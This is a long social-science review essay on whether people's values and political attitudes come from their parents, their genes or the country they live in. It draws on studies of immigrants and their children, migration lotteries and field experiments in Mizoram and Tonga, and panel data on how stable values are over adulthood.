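Wimmer and Soehl (2014) propose that legal or social disadvantage, rather than parents teaching their children what they learned at home, explains lasting differences in values. They used the European Social Survey to compare 305 immigrant groups with the majority in 23 countries, in a sample of almost 100,000 people. Only groups that faced such disadvantage differed significantly from the majority in their values. A distant language or religion, including Islam, did not in itself lead to different values, and neither did continuing ties with the country of origin.

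Disadvantaged immigrants themselves differed because their countries of origin had values further from the majority's. Wimmer and Soehl attribute the difference among their children to blocked adaptation. Children kept out of the majority's institutions and social circles have less opportunity and less reason to adopt its values, so they keep some of their parents' values.

The two explanations predict different results. Let D be 1 for people in a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and extend the equation for the second generation:

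v = a + bP + cD + e(P × D) + error

If culture simply passes from parent to child, the parents' country should matter equally in every group, so b should be clearly above zero and e close to zero. If differences last only where something blocks adaptation, b should be about zero and e positive.

In a similar comparison, Luttmer and Singhal divided the second generation by the percentage of people in each immigrant group who described themselves as an ethnic minority. The coefficient on the parents' country was .58 in groups above the median and .15 in groups below it, where it was not significantly different from zero. That makes b about .15 and e about .43, which fits blocked adaptation better. But people can call themselves a minority without being disadvantaged, and some groups may do so because they have kept their parents' culture.

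Ng found a similar pattern among Muslim immigrants in Europe. They held more traditional views of gender roles than other immigrants, but their children were as liberal as the children of non-Muslim immigrants. Within Muslim families, people with friends and relatives from the majority had more egalitarian views, while contact at work or in the neighbourhood was not linked to such views. Friendship may change attitudes, or people with egalitarian views may make such friends more easily.

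Being a child of immigrants may also create differences that the parents didn't bring from abroad. Moriconi, Peri and Turati, in *Are Immigrants More Left Leaning than Natives?*, studied votes in 22 European countries between 2001 and 2017. Children of immigrants voted further to the left than otherwise similar children of natives, even after the researchers removed the average effect of each country of origin, so the gap can't be explained by parents coming from left-leaning countries. A more plausible reason is something immigrants' children share wherever their parents came from, such as experience of discrimination or a dislike of parties that oppose immigration.

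The inheritance view could still be partly right, because Wimmer and Soehl's test could easily miss small differences in groups without a disadvantage. Suppose the parents' country is half a point from the majority on a five-point scale, and the children keep .23 of that gap. They would differ from the majority by .12 of a point. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, the average for a group of 50 people has a standard error of .14, so the difference would not show up. Regressions that pool many groups can detect it, which may be why Luttmer and Singhal found an overall effect of origin.

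The two views are partly compatible, since parents can pass on values and disadvantage can determine how long those values last. If so, the values of a woman born in Berlin to Turkish parents depend on both her parents and how Germany treats families like hers. With the same parents but easier access to citizenship, she might have grown up with values closer to those of her German classmates.

### Could the effect of origin be genetic?

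Immigrants give their children genes as well as an upbringing, and none of these regressions separates the effects of the two. The heritability of attitudes within a country cannot be used to separate them either, because it does not explain why the averages of two countries differ.

Some of the findings are hard to explain by genes alone. A husband's ancestry predicted how much his wife worked, even though she did not inherit his genes, but his genes may have influenced what he expected of her. Fernández and Fogli also found that origin had a stronger effect in groups whose members tended to live in the same neighbourhoods, which suggests that neighbours pass on beliefs too. The fading of trust over four generations is weaker evidence against a purely genetic explanation, because genetic resemblance to people in the country of origin would fade as well. After several generations of mixed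 marriages, a person who names Italy as the main country of origin may have only one Italian great-grandparent.

Selection is a separate problem, but it biases the estimate of b only if the gap in views between emigrants and their compatriots is related to the home average. This could happen if, for example, countries that strongly favour redistribution send mainly poor emigrants, who stand to gain from it. If emigrants from every country were half a point less keen on redistribution than the people they left behind, a would fall by half a point and b would stay the same.

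Luttmer and Singhal tested this among the migrants themselves by raising the number of control variables from 96 to 459, including occupation, industry and parents' education. The coefficient fell only from .34 to .29. Studying many destinations also helps, because Poles who move to Germany are probably selected differently from those who move to Ireland. If people choose countries that suit their politics, the method will understate the effect of origin, because migrants from different places will be more alike within each destination. The American studies lack this advantage because they cover only one destination.

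Children adopted from abroad would provide the most direct check on genes. A boy born in Korea and raised by Swedish parents in Sweden has Korean ancestry but not a Korean home. Other people may still treat him as foreign, as they would the son of Korean immigrants. If the influences simply add together, the coefficients on the country of origin would be

b(children of immigrants) = upbringing + genes + treatment by others

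b(adoptees) = genes + treatment by others

Subtracting the estimate for adoptees from the estimate for immigrants' children leaves the effect of being raised by immigrant parents. If b were .23 for immigrants' children and .05 for adoptees (the .05 is invented), upbringing would account for .18. An estimate near zero for adoptees would be evidence against both genes and treatment by people outside the family as explanations, unless their effects cancelled out.

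None of the second-generation studies above makes this comparison. Many of the Minnesota adoptees came from abroad, but the researchers compared them with their adoptive parents, not with people in their countries of birth. A proper test would need adoptees from many countries who left as infants, since a child who arrived at six would bring some of their birth country's culture. Selection would also be a problem, because parents who give up a child for adoption abroad are probably no more typical of their country than emigrants are.

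## Adults measured before and after they moved

The children of immigrants grow up in the new country, so they can't show whether moving changes values a person already holds. Researchers can test this by giving migrants the same questionnaire before and after they move. Each migrant has the same genes, parents and childhood both times, and differs only in country of residence and the time that has passed.

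People who are about to emigrate are hard to find and study. Ingrian Finns are mostly descendants of Finnish colonists who settled near what is now St Petersburg in the 17th century. They gave researchers an unusual opportunity because Finland let those who passed a language test move there. In *Group-level and intraindividual stability of national stereotypes*, Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo (2013) describe recruiting 325 prospective migrants and family members, with an average age of 43, in Russia in spring 2008.

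In one study, 145 Ingrian Finns reported their values before moving to Finland and again about 19 months later, roughly half a year after they arrived. On average, universalism and security had become more important to them, and power and achievement less important. By the second follow-up, about two years after the move, 136 migrants remained in the study and these changes had begun to fade.

Values usually change little after emigration. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) pooled studies that had measured values more than once. The average change after emigration was between .20 and .22 of a standard deviation, based on only three or four samples for each group of values. A rise of .20 would take someone from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile. The passing of time alone was associated with changes of .28 to .46. These figures are positive for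 both openness to change and conservation, which are opposites, so they probably show the size of the change, not its direction.

The Ingrian averages also describe individual migrants poorly. Across the ten values, any two migrants' patterns of change had only 2 per cent of their variance in common, which corresponds to a correlation of about .14. Some of this disagreement must be measurement error, because subtracting one imperfect score from another leaves a worse one. If ρ is the share of the variation in each score that is not error, and r is the correlation between the two scores, the corresponding share for the difference is

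(ρ − r)/(1 − r)

With ρ at .75 and r at .60, the reliability of the change scores is .15/.40, or about .38. More than 60 per cent of the apparent differences in how people changed would therefore be noise. The migrants may have reacted to Finland very differently from one another, but the 2 per cent figure makes their reactions look more varied than they were.

### Why the changes may have faded

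One explanation is that adults have stable priorities, which an upheaval disturbs only briefly. Another is that the migrants were reacting to their circumstances, which then improved. Among all the participants, including family members, 61 per cent had worked full-time in Russia and 3 per cent had been unemployed. At the first follow-up, 49 per cent were unemployed. If Schwartz is right that people care more about security and power when they can't get them, the migrants should have come to value both more. They valued security more but power less, perhaps because they stopped wanting a status they had little hope of regaining.

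Both explanations predict that the average will return to its old level, but they differ about the migrants who stayed unemployed. These migrants should also have returned to their old priorities if values are deeply stable, but not if the changes were a reaction to hardship. The group averages don't show whether they did, and two years is too short to tell whether the return was complete.

The migrants might also have been adopting Finnish values. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues doubt that this explains why the migrants came to value security more, because security is not especially important in Finland. They attribute the increase to the insecurity of a migrant's life. But Lönnqvist and colleagues found that the migrants increasingly saw the typical Finn as valuing tradition and security rather than stimulation, so they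 could have been copying what they believed Finns valued.

Dropout is a less likely explanation. Suppose that security had risen by .20 on average among the 145 migrants, and that the nine who then left had each risen by a full point. The average for the rest would be

(145 × .20 − 9 × 1.0)/136 = .15

Even if the people who left had changed five times as much as the average, three quarters of the rise would remain. It is harder to rule out an effect of the 2008 financial crisis, which began just after the first questionnaires and could have made people in Russia more concerned about security too. Only a comparison with similar people who stayed there could show how much of the change was due to moving.

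### Values on arrival

Migrants may already hold the values of the country they choose. Someone who dislikes conformity has a reason to move from a country that expects a lot of it to one that expects less. Psychologists call this self-selection, as opposed to socialisation, in which people acquire the values of a place by living there.

Bardi and colleagues looked for both in 151 Polish migrants to Britain, who answered a questionnaire within three months of arriving and again nine and 18 months later. The researchers used the European Social Survey to compare people aged 20 to 40 in the two countries, and compared the new arrivals with the Polish group. In the first two columns of the table, a positive number means the British or the migrants gave a value more importance than people in Poland did.

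| Value | Britain minus Poland | New arrivals minus Poland | Migrants' change over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | .24 | .17 | .15 |
| Stimulation | .21 | .47 | −.03 |
| Hedonism | .62 | −.06 | −.06 |
| Benevolence | .28 | .10 | .02 |
| Tradition | −.27 | −.44 | .07 |
| Conformity | −.68 | −.49 | .01 |
| Security | −.13 | −.25 | .06 |
| Power | −.26 | −.73 | .34 |

The new arrivals already differed significantly from people in Poland on every value except hedonism and benevolence, and each difference was in the direction of British values. After they arrived, only self-direction and power changed significantly. On conformity, the new arrivals differed from people in Poland by .49 points, which was 72 per cent of the .68-point gap between the two countries, and they moved no closer to British levels afterwards. Anyone who surveyed them only at the end would have wrongly concluded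 that life in Britain had made them less conformist.

However, the migrants often went beyond the British average, especially for stimulation and power. This suggests that they were people inclined to emigrate anywhere, rather than people who chose Britain for its values. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to study Poles who moved to a more traditional country than Poland. Many people also move for practical reasons, and 19 per cent of these migrants had been unemployed before they left.

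The two changes after arrival are also ambiguous. The rise in power brought the migrants closer to the British average, which Bardi and colleagues interpret as socialisation, but it also brought them closer to the Polish average, because they had started below both. Self-direction rose well past the British level. The best evidence for socialisation is that the overall difference between the migrants' and British respondents' values shrank by about half, from an effect size of .31 to .16.

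Some of the apparent selection on power among the Poles could be a brief effect of moving. Power became less important to the Ingrian Finns after they moved, and the changes later began to fade. The Poles first answered after their move, so power may have been temporarily less important to them too. A similar effect can't explain why the Poles gave security low importance, because security became more important to the Ingrian Finns.

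University students are a clearer example of selection, because Bardi and colleagues also questioned applicants 8 to 11 months before their courses began. Prospective business students already valued power 1.29 points more than prospective psychology students did. However, choosing a course is a smaller step than emigrating.

The migrants' rank order was moderately stable. Over the 18 months, the correlation between migrants' first and last scores ranged from .50 for self-direction to .69 for security and tradition. The Poles who were most traditional on arrival were therefore usually still among the most traditional at the end.

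### Country of birth and country of residence

Larger surveys cover many more countries but question each migrant only once. Rudnev (2013), in *Value Adaptation to a New Social Environment*, used the European Social Survey to study 11,220 people who were born in one of 34 countries and lived in another. The model divides a migrant's score into four parts:

v = overall average + birth country + country of residence + individual difference

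Because people from each country live in many others, Rudnev could estimate the effects of country of origin and country of residence at once. In a second analysis, Rudnev tested how closely migrants' values followed the average values of natives in each of the two countries. A coefficient of 1 would mean that migrants' values differ between countries by as much as natives' values do.

| Values | Variation by birth country | Variation by residence | Coefficient, birth country | Coefficient, residence |
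|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 2% | 12% | .29 | .77 |
| Conservation | 2% | 14% | .30 | .91 |
| Self-transcendence | 2% | 6% | .21 | .74 |
| Self-enhancement | 2% | 5% | .18 | .73 |

On these estimates, if two Portuguese migrants lived in countries where natives' average conservation scores were one point apart, their scores would differ by .91 on average. Two migrants living in the same country, but born in countries one point apart, would differ by only .30. However, at least 84 per cent of the variation was between individuals and was not associated with either the country of residence or the country of birth.

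Rudnev concludes that values keep changing after childhood, but self-selection could produce similar figures without anyone's values changing. The Poles had already covered 72 per cent of the gap in conformity when they arrived, close to the lowest coefficient for residence. They had covered none of the gap in hedonism, so selection probably can't explain everything. Interviewers usually questioned migrants in the same language as natives, which may have made the two groups' answers more alike.

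Rudnev's defence is that over 90 per cent of the sample had moved before age 15, so their parents had chosen to move. This figure is almost certainly too high. The survey recorded length of residence only in broad bands, and Rudnev classified people as late arrivals only if they were 35 or younger and had certain combinations of age and length of residence. Everyone else counted as an early arrival, even someone aged 50 who had moved at 45. Since 84 per cent of the sample were over 30, the "early" group must include many people who moved as adults.

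People who had lived in their new country longer did not score significantly higher or lower on any of the values, but this doesn't settle the matter either. If values adapt, migrants should become more open in an open country and less open in a conservative one, and these changes could cancel out across Europe. A better test would be whether migrants' values get closer to natives' values the longer they stay.

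### Americans who changed states

By following the same people over time, researchers can remove one kind of selection. Cantoni and Pons (2022), in *Does Context Outweigh Individual Characteristics in Driving Voting Behavior?*, used records covering most Americans of voting age at six general elections from 2008 to 2018. In simplified form, their model is

y = person + state + election + error

where y is 1 if someone voted and 0 otherwise. The term for the person absorbs everything constant about them, including a lifelong habit of voting. If keen voters prefer states where most people vote, this won't distort the estimate, because each mover's later behaviour is compared with their own earlier behaviour.

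When people moved to another state, their turnout shifted towards the new state's by about 40 per cent of the difference between the two. Someone who moved from a state with 50 per cent turnout to one with 60 per cent would become about 4 percentage points more likely to vote. Place accounted for 37 per cent of the gap between high-turnout and low-turnout states, and the people living there accounted for the rest. For registration with a party, place accounted for 22 to 44 per cent, depending on the measure. These percentages are shares of the differences between states, so they can't be compared with heritabilities, which are shares of the differences between people.

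Selection could still bias the results if people move when their politics are already changing. A man who is becoming more conservative might leave California for Texas and register as a Republican, but he would have done so even if he had stayed. Cantoni and Pons found no sign of movers drifting towards their new state's pattern before they left, which makes this less likely. But an event such as a divorce or a religious conversion could still have prompted both the move and a sudden change in politics, a possibility that random assignment would also rule out.

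Turnout changed by the first election after the move, but party registration changed more gradually. The immediate change in turnout suggests that voting rules and close contests matter more than new friends, and people can respond to easier registration without caring more about civic duty. The slower change in party registration is more consistent with the influence of neighbours and colleagues. Differences in primary election rules explain little of it, since the change was almost as large for moves between states with the same rules. But a party label is a weak guide to a person's values, and all these movers stayed in one country.

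### Age at arrival

Place effects on voting were larger for younger adults. Children might be influenced even more, and some psychologists have proposed a sensitive period, an age range in which people absorb a new culture especially easily. People who arrive young have usually been in the country longer, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of age at arrival from the effect of time spent there.

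Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011), in *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, studied 232 immigrants from Hong Kong to Vancouver who had arrived at ages from 1 to 50 and lived in Canada for 2 to 39 years. They asked how strongly people identified with Canadian culture, with items such as enjoying typical North American jokes. If A is age at arrival and the average arrival age is 19.5, their estimates imply that each extra year in Canada changed a person's score by

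.008 − .003(A − 19.5)

This is a gain of about .05 points a year for someone who arrived at 5, and a loss of about .02 points a year for someone who arrived at 30, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Longer exposure alone can't explain this pattern, because the same number of years was associated with a larger gain in people who had arrived young.

Cheung and colleagues put the end of the sensitive period at about age 14.5, the arrival age at which the yearly gain stopped being statistically significant. With the same decline, a larger sample would have kept the gain significant up to a later arrival age. Their equation also assumes that the gain declines steadily with arrival age, so it could not reveal a sudden drop. A later study of immigrants to the United States also found that people who arrived older identified less with the new country, but it found no similar cut-off.

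Brothers and sisters allow a closer comparison. Kunievsky (2026), in *The Effect of Age at Arrival*, compared siblings from about 300 immigrant families in Britain who had arrived at different ages, on average at 5, and were about 24 when they answered four questions about gender roles. The distance between immigrants' answers and those of people born in Britain is

TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of the two groups that chose answer k. If 30 per cent of immigrants and 20 per cent of the British-born agreed with a statement and everyone else disagreed, TV would be ½(.10 + .10) = .10, so one immigrant in ten would have to switch answers for the groups to match.

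For the statement that a husband should earn money while his wife looks after the home, the distance was .148. Kunievsky estimates that it would fall by 57 per cent, to .063, if all the immigrants had arrived at birth. Arrival age made essentially no difference for families from Western Europe, the United States or Canada, where views of gender roles are closer to British ones. We would expect this pattern if children learn these views from the country around them.

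Siblings who moved together have lived in Britain for the same number of years, so length of residence can't explain a difference between them. But the one who arrived younger was also born later, and younger people may hold more egalitarian views wherever they grew up. Any estimate has to separate the effect of age at arrival from the effect of being born later.

Both studies suggest that a year in a new country changes a child more than an adult, at least in cultural identity and attitudes to gender roles. This may be because children go to school there, rather than because they are more impressionable. A child who arrives in Britain at 4 gets all their schooling there, one who arrives at 12 gets about a third, and an adult gets none. Adults might change as much as children if they too spent their days with British classmates and teachers.

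## Migration assigned by experiment or lottery

The migrants in Vancouver, Britain and Finland moved because they or their parents had decided to, so selection may explain some of the results. Random assignment deals with this objection. If chance determines which of several hundred would-be migrants get the opportunity to leave, those who get it will on average be no more curious, ambitious or tolerant than the rest, and the two groups will also be similar in traits that nobody has thought to measure. The gap between their later answers then estimates an average effect in Holland's sense.

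Such experiments are rare because researchers can't grant visas, and smaller kinds of help often have no effect. In the World Bank's *A successful intervention to boost international migration*, the economist David McKenzie recalls that he and two colleagues offered people in the Philippines information, a recruitment website and help with documents, but this did not increase the number who went abroad.

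### Hotel and restaurant jobs in the Gulf

Gaikwad, Hanson and Tóth (2022), in *Bridging the Gulf*, had more success in Mizoram, a remote and mostly Christian state in north-east India where few people had contacts abroad. In summer 2018 they recruited 392 people who wanted to work overseas. Their average age was 23, and only 14 per cent had a job. The researchers paired applicants of similar age, sex, education and English, and randomly chose one member of each pair to be offered a place in a programme. It started with a free five-week course in hotel and restaurant work. In 2019, participants had interviews with employers in the Persian Gulf, such as Pizza Hut and Mandarin Oriental, who offered jobs to most of the people they interviewed.

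A survey firm telephoned both groups in early 2021, about two years after the first migrants left, and reached 248 people. By then 23 per cent of those who received the offer had moved abroad, compared with 3 per cent of the control group.

More than a third of the participants were lost, which could have undone the benefit of random assignment, but the response rates were similar (66 per cent with the offer and 61 per cent without). Among those who answered, the group with the offer had been slightly more tolerant at the start, but adjusting for this hardly changed the result for tolerance. Everyone in both groups had applied and wanted to go, so the results may not hold for people who would rather stay at home.

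### The effect of an offer and the effect of moving

The offer raised tolerance of other nationalities and ethnic groups by .35 of a standard deviation. But most people with the offer never went abroad, so this figure averages those who moved with a much larger number who didn't. If the offer affected only the people it sent abroad, their change must have been large enough to produce the whole difference between the groups:

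effect of moving = effect of the offer / (share who moved with the offer − share who moved without it)

For tolerance, this gives .354/(.23 − .03) = 1.77. Gaikwad and colleagues report 1.79, presumably because they used unrounded shares. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 96th percentile.

The estimate is very uncertain. Judging by the p-values, the 95 per cent intervals run from about .1 to .6 for the offer and from about .4 to 3.2 for moving. McKenzie notes that the offer led only about 26 more of the people surveyed to migrate, and advises caution about any effect of migration itself.

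In the control group, 32 per cent moved elsewhere in India, mostly to big cities and tourist centres, compared with 13 per cent of those with the offer. For every hundred people, the offer sent 20 more abroad and kept 19 from moving within India. The experiment therefore mostly compares a job in Kuwait or Dubai with a job in Delhi or Goa, rather than with staying in Mizoram.

### Contact and tolerance

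The tolerance index combined views of Bangladeshis, Pakistanis, Middle Easterners and Europeans with a question about whether a relative could marry someone who was not Mizo, the state's main ethnic group. Among people who received the offer, 65 per cent accepted such a marriage, compared with 52 per cent of those who did not. Views of Middle Easterners improved most, although Middle Easterners were usually the migrants' employers or customers rather than their equals.

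*Bridging the gulf* (Toth, Gaikwad and Hanson 2024), the published version of the research, attributes the change to migrants' contact with the Filipinos, Nepalis and Pakistanis who shared their rooms and shifts. If contact matters, the offer should have had the most effect on people likely to take it up. To test this, the researchers used answers from before the programme to predict who would migrate, then compared the offer's effect on likely migrants with its effect on everyone else.

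| Effect of the offer on | 68 likely migrants | 180 others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving abroad | +59 points | +6 points |
| Contact with other groups | +1.36 SD | +.18 SD |
| Tolerance | +.87 SD | +.16 SD |
| Chance of choosing "citizen of the world" | +3 points | +13 points |

Contact and tolerance both rose much more in the likely migrants. The migrants' relatives, who stayed in Mizoram, received part of the migrants' wages but became no more tolerant, so money is an unlikely explanation. This doesn't prove that contact was the cause, because random assignment also led the migrants to leave home, take a first proper job and learn to live among strangers.

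The training course may also have raised tolerance. In the control group, 43 per cent attended a similar course, and Gaikwad and colleagues found that they were not significantly more tolerant than the others. This is weak evidence against an effect, since the comparison included only 118 people and the estimated difference was .26 of a standard deviation. But attendance was only about 14 percentage points higher among people with the offer, so even if a course did raise tolerance by .26, it would explain .14 × .26 = .04 of the .35.

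The result in the bottom row of the table doesn't fit the contact explanation. Asked which identity described them best, 23 per cent of people with the offer chose "citizen of the world", compared with 14 per cent of the control group. The increase was no larger among likely migrants, and most of it came from people who had little chance of leaving. There were so few likely migrants that this could be due to chance. But someone who trains for a job in Dubai might also begin to feel like a citizen of the world before leaving, or without ever leaving.

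### Self-reliance and opposition to redistribution

*How Migrating Overseas Shapes Political Preferences* (Gaikwad, Hanson and Tóth, 2025) reports that the offer also reduced support for taxation and redistribution by .35 of a standard deviation. The share who disagreed that the government should reduce income differences rose from 7 to 16 per cent. The share who thought it "very possible" for a poor person to become rich through hard work rose from 50 to 63 per cent.

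People with the offer were earning more than twice as much on average and may have wanted to keep their money, though few had much to lose, because income taxes are low in Mizoram and often non-existent in the Gulf. Their families also became better off, but their relatives, unlike them, became more supportive of government action against inequality: 73 per cent strongly supported it, compared with 61 per cent of relatives in the control group. Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that how people get their money matters. The parents had received theirs from someone else, while the migrants had earned theirs in an unfamiliar country, and in interviews many migrants described themselves as more confident and independent than their friends at home.

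The other mechanism they propose is expected mobility, the belief that one is about to do better. In early 2019, after the course but before anyone had a job offer, the researchers surveyed the participants. People in the programme already opposed redistribution more than the control group, by .21 of a standard deviation. They were also more optimistic about their economic prospects, and more of them had applied for passports. Neither wages nor life abroad can explain this early difference, because it appeared before either could have had an effect.

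This early change undermines the estimate of the effect of moving, which assumes that the offer affected only those it sent abroad. Under that assumption, moving increased opposition to redistribution by .35/.20 = 1.75 standard deviations. If .21 of the difference came from raised hopes and lasted until 2021, moving would account for only the remaining .14, and its effect would be .14/.20 = .70. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the hopes of people who never got a job abroad may have faded. The effect of the offer is therefore safer to quote.

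### Views of democracy after living in an autocracy

The Gulf states are rich autocracies, and many migrants came back impressed by the roads, the safety and the handling of the pandemic. In *Bringing Autocracy Home?*, Gaikwad, Hanson and Tóth (2024) tested whether the experience made democracy less attractive to them. On an index of three questions that set democracy against effective government or economic growth, people with the offer scored 0.10 standard deviations lower, which is not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.16, so a moderate fall in support for democracy is possible.

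The two groups did differ on one of the three questions. When asked in general terms, 37 per cent of people with the offer preferred a democracy that leaves problems unsolved to an authoritarian government that solves them, compared with 50 per cent of the control group. Answers to the other two questions, which asked specifically about India or Mizoram, hardly differed. In interviews, most migrants still said they would rather live in a democracy. One remembered that when a ruler died, shops closed for days and people were not supposed to smile.

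The offer raised trust in Indian governments by .26 of a standard deviation, although the researchers had predicted that migrants would lose trust. They suggest that people who have lived under both systems come to value democratic institutions more. However, they asked whether governments were trustworthy and capable, not whether they were democratic. Mizoram's state government had helped to run the programme, and views of that government improved most clearly, so part of the effect may be gratitude.

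People with the offer also took part in politics more, for instance by attending rallies or working for candidates. The effect was .29 standard deviations after adjusting for how active people had been at the start. But much of this activity probably took place around the state election of December 2018, before anyone had left, so life under an autocracy can't have caused it.

### Tongans who won a place in New Zealand

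New Zealand admits some migrants from Tonga by ballot. This creates a natural experiment, because the losers wanted to move just as much as the winners. Migrants' incomes rose by 263 per cent in the first year, and Gibson, McKenzie and colleagues (2015) found a gain of similar size almost a decade later.

In *The Long-Term Impact of International Migration on Economic Decision-Making*, Gibson, McKenzie and colleagues (2016) followed up applicants after ten years and measured their willingness to take risks, patience (willingness to wait for a larger reward) and belief in free markets. Migration had no significant effect on any of them. Gibson and colleagues take this as support for economic models that treat such preferences as fixed, though they note that other studies have found changes after bad experiences. A ten-year follow-up should have had a good chance of detecting a large change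 in people's attitude to risk if a new country and a permanent rise in income had caused one.

### Why the two experiments may disagree

Patience and willingness to take risks are general dispositions, and life in New Zealand need not change them. Opinions of Pakistanis are easier to change, because a young Mizo who had never met a Pakistani could learn a great deal from a single roommate. The two experiments don't conflict on these outcomes, since they measured different things.

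Pro-market beliefs are harder to reconcile with the Mizoram results, because they are close to the belief that hard work makes poor people rich. The destinations may explain the difference. Tongans who settle in New Zealand can benefit from its public services, whereas migrant workers in the Gulf can't become citizens and have no claim to government benefits. A Mizo waiter who succeeds in Kuwait therefore has more reason to think he did so without government help.

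Time is another possible reason. The Mizoram survey was done about two years after people began to leave, when roughly half of the migrants were still abroad. Their attitudes could fade once they return home, as the changes in the Ingrian Finns' values had begun to do after two years. Optimism about a first job may also be short-lived. If the Tongan winners went through a similar phase, it could have ended long before the ten-year survey. Surveying the Mizo participants again in 2029 would help show whether their attitudes last.

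Politeness may also have influenced the answers in Mizoram. The study's organisers had given people with the offer a free course, and in some cases a job, before asking what they thought of foreigners. The likely migrants had the most to be grateful for, so their larger rise in tolerance doesn't rule this out. Politeness is a less likely explanation for the results on redistribution, because people trying to please a survey team backed by the state government would be unlikely to say that the state should do less. In Tonga, the researchers measured risk-taking and patience with experimental tasks, which politeness probably affects less than it affects answers to opinion questions.

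Most of what changed in Mizoram was attitudes rather than values. Migrants could have warmed to Bangladeshis and Pakistanis because they were good colleagues, without caring more about people in general, as a rise in universalism would require. The question about hard work measures a belief about how the world works rather than what someone wants from it. The Tongan outcomes aren't values in Schwartz's sense either, although a taste for risk is close to his value of stimulation. None of these reported results comes from a questionnaire on basic values like the one the Polish migrants answered in Britain, so the best evidence on whether moving changes such values still comes from people who chose to move.

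## Which values follow genes, home or country, and which last

Panel studies can show how much values change in an ordinary adult life, because researchers ask the same people the same questions years apart, and most of those people stay in one country. Studies of migrants can't show this, because few adults emigrate and those who do face an unusual upheaval.

Researchers usually measure the stability of basic values by correlating people's scores on two occasions (the retest correlation). In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) gave Schwartz's questionnaire to 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart. Averaged over the ten values, the correlation was .69 across the first four years and .77 across the next four. For a single value with those correlations, the 95 per cent intervals would be about .62 to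 .75 and .72 to .81. Measurement error lowers both correlations. If error made up a fifth of the variation in each score (an assumed share), the correlations for the values themselves would be .69/.80 = .86 and .77/.80 = .96.

Teenagers' values are much less stable than adults'. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* found that correlations between scores at about 15 and about 18 ranged from .30 for freedom to choose one's own actions to .56 for obeying rules. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) describes values as "highly stable" over three years in 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75. The exception was conservation values among women, which were most stable at age 50 and less stable afterwards.

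The average importance of values still changes while the rank order holds. In Vecchione and colleagues' sample, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important on average, and achievement less. Three years is too short to see much of this change. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes German panels that ran for 18 years or more, in which average priorities kept changing until about age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation rose with age, and self-enhancement fell.

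### Settled dispositions or active updating

A retest correlation below 1 can mean that people changed for good or that their answers wobbled. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, separated the two with three interviews over four years. They used 183 items from the General Social Survey and predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

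y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

If people have settled dispositions and their answers only fluctuate around them, the answer from two years ago predicts their current answer no better than the one from four years ago, and φ is .5. If people update their views and keep the new ones, the more recent answer predicts better and φ moves towards 1.

Most estimates fell between .5 and .6, and 75 of the 183 items showed no sign of updating. Lasting change was rare on the question of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of these changes had been lasting, about half of the 257, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, had changed lastingly. This looks slightly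 too low. If people who had really changed always kept the new answer, and the rest kept it half the time, there must have been 37 of them (37 + 220/2 = 147), or 1.6 per cent.

People showed no updating after 30 in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative, but they showed updating in party identification at all ages. A liberal Republican seems more likely to become a Democrat than to become a conservative. Views on gay marriage also showed clear updating from 2006 to 2014, when leading politicians were changing their positions.

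*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), by Philipp Lersch, used panels lasting up to 36 years and fitted a separate line to each person's answers. A model with lasting individual change fitted best on 297 of 428 questions, but the changes were small, averaging about .07 of a standard deviation in ten years.

Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, therefore asked how much people change instead of whether they do. For 609 items from seven panels in five countries, they calculated

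ω = V(C)/[V(C) + V(D)]

V(C) is variation from people changing steadily in one direction during the panel, and V(D) is variation from stable differences between people. Neither includes short-lived fluctuation or error. The median ω was .094 and the highest was .26, and even for gay marriage ω was only .05.

The items closest to basic values were less stable than most. When British adults rated how important various things in life were to them, ω was .16 for being independent and .19 for money. Both figures are low, but more than twice the .07 for Americans' party identification.

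An ω of zero should be interpreted with some caution. For trust, ω was .00 in the General Social Survey, but .12 and .13 in a British panel and another American one. Kiley and Vaisey found updating on all six of the General Social Survey's questions about gay rights, yet ω was .00 for two of them in the same panels. With only three answers from each person, slow change is hard to tell from noise. People who change and later change back are also counted as fluctuating.

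### The comparison

The table puts these results beside those from twins, adoptees and migrants. Figures for heritability and the home are shares of the differences between people in one population. A country coefficient is the share of the gap between two countries' averages that is also found between people from those countries, or between migrants living in them. Unlabelled figures in the last column are ω. A dash means none of the studies discussed so far gives an estimate, though others may.

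| | Heritability | Home | Country of origin | Country of residence | Change in adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic values | .26 for single values, .44 for the two dimensions | .08 | Coefficient .18 to .30 | Coefficient .73 to .91 | Four-year retest correlation .69 to .77 |
| Ideology | .58 men, .34 women | .02 men, .14 women | 43% of gaps between US ancestry groups and the norm had halved by the fourth generation | — | .08 |
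| Party | .13 men, .10 women | .38 men, .44 women | Some effect on migrants' votes | US states only: 22 to 44% of the gap in registration | .07 |
| Religious affiliation | Very low | Strong, no figure | — | — | .03 to .11 in young adults |
| Devoutness | .41 to .43 | .37 in young adults | — | — | .08 |
| Trust | — | — | Coefficient .39 in immigrants, .22 by the fourth generation | Five of seven US groups at least halfway to the norm by the fourth generation | .00 to .13 |
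| Gender roles | — | — | 64% of gaps had halved by the fourth generation | Arriving at birth would remove 57% of the gap on one question | .03 |
| Redistribution | — | Some effect of adoptive parents on egalitarianism | Coefficient .34 in migrants, .23 in their children | Offer of work abroad: −.35 SD | .05 |
| Tolerance | — | — | — | Offer of work abroad: +.35 SD | .00 |

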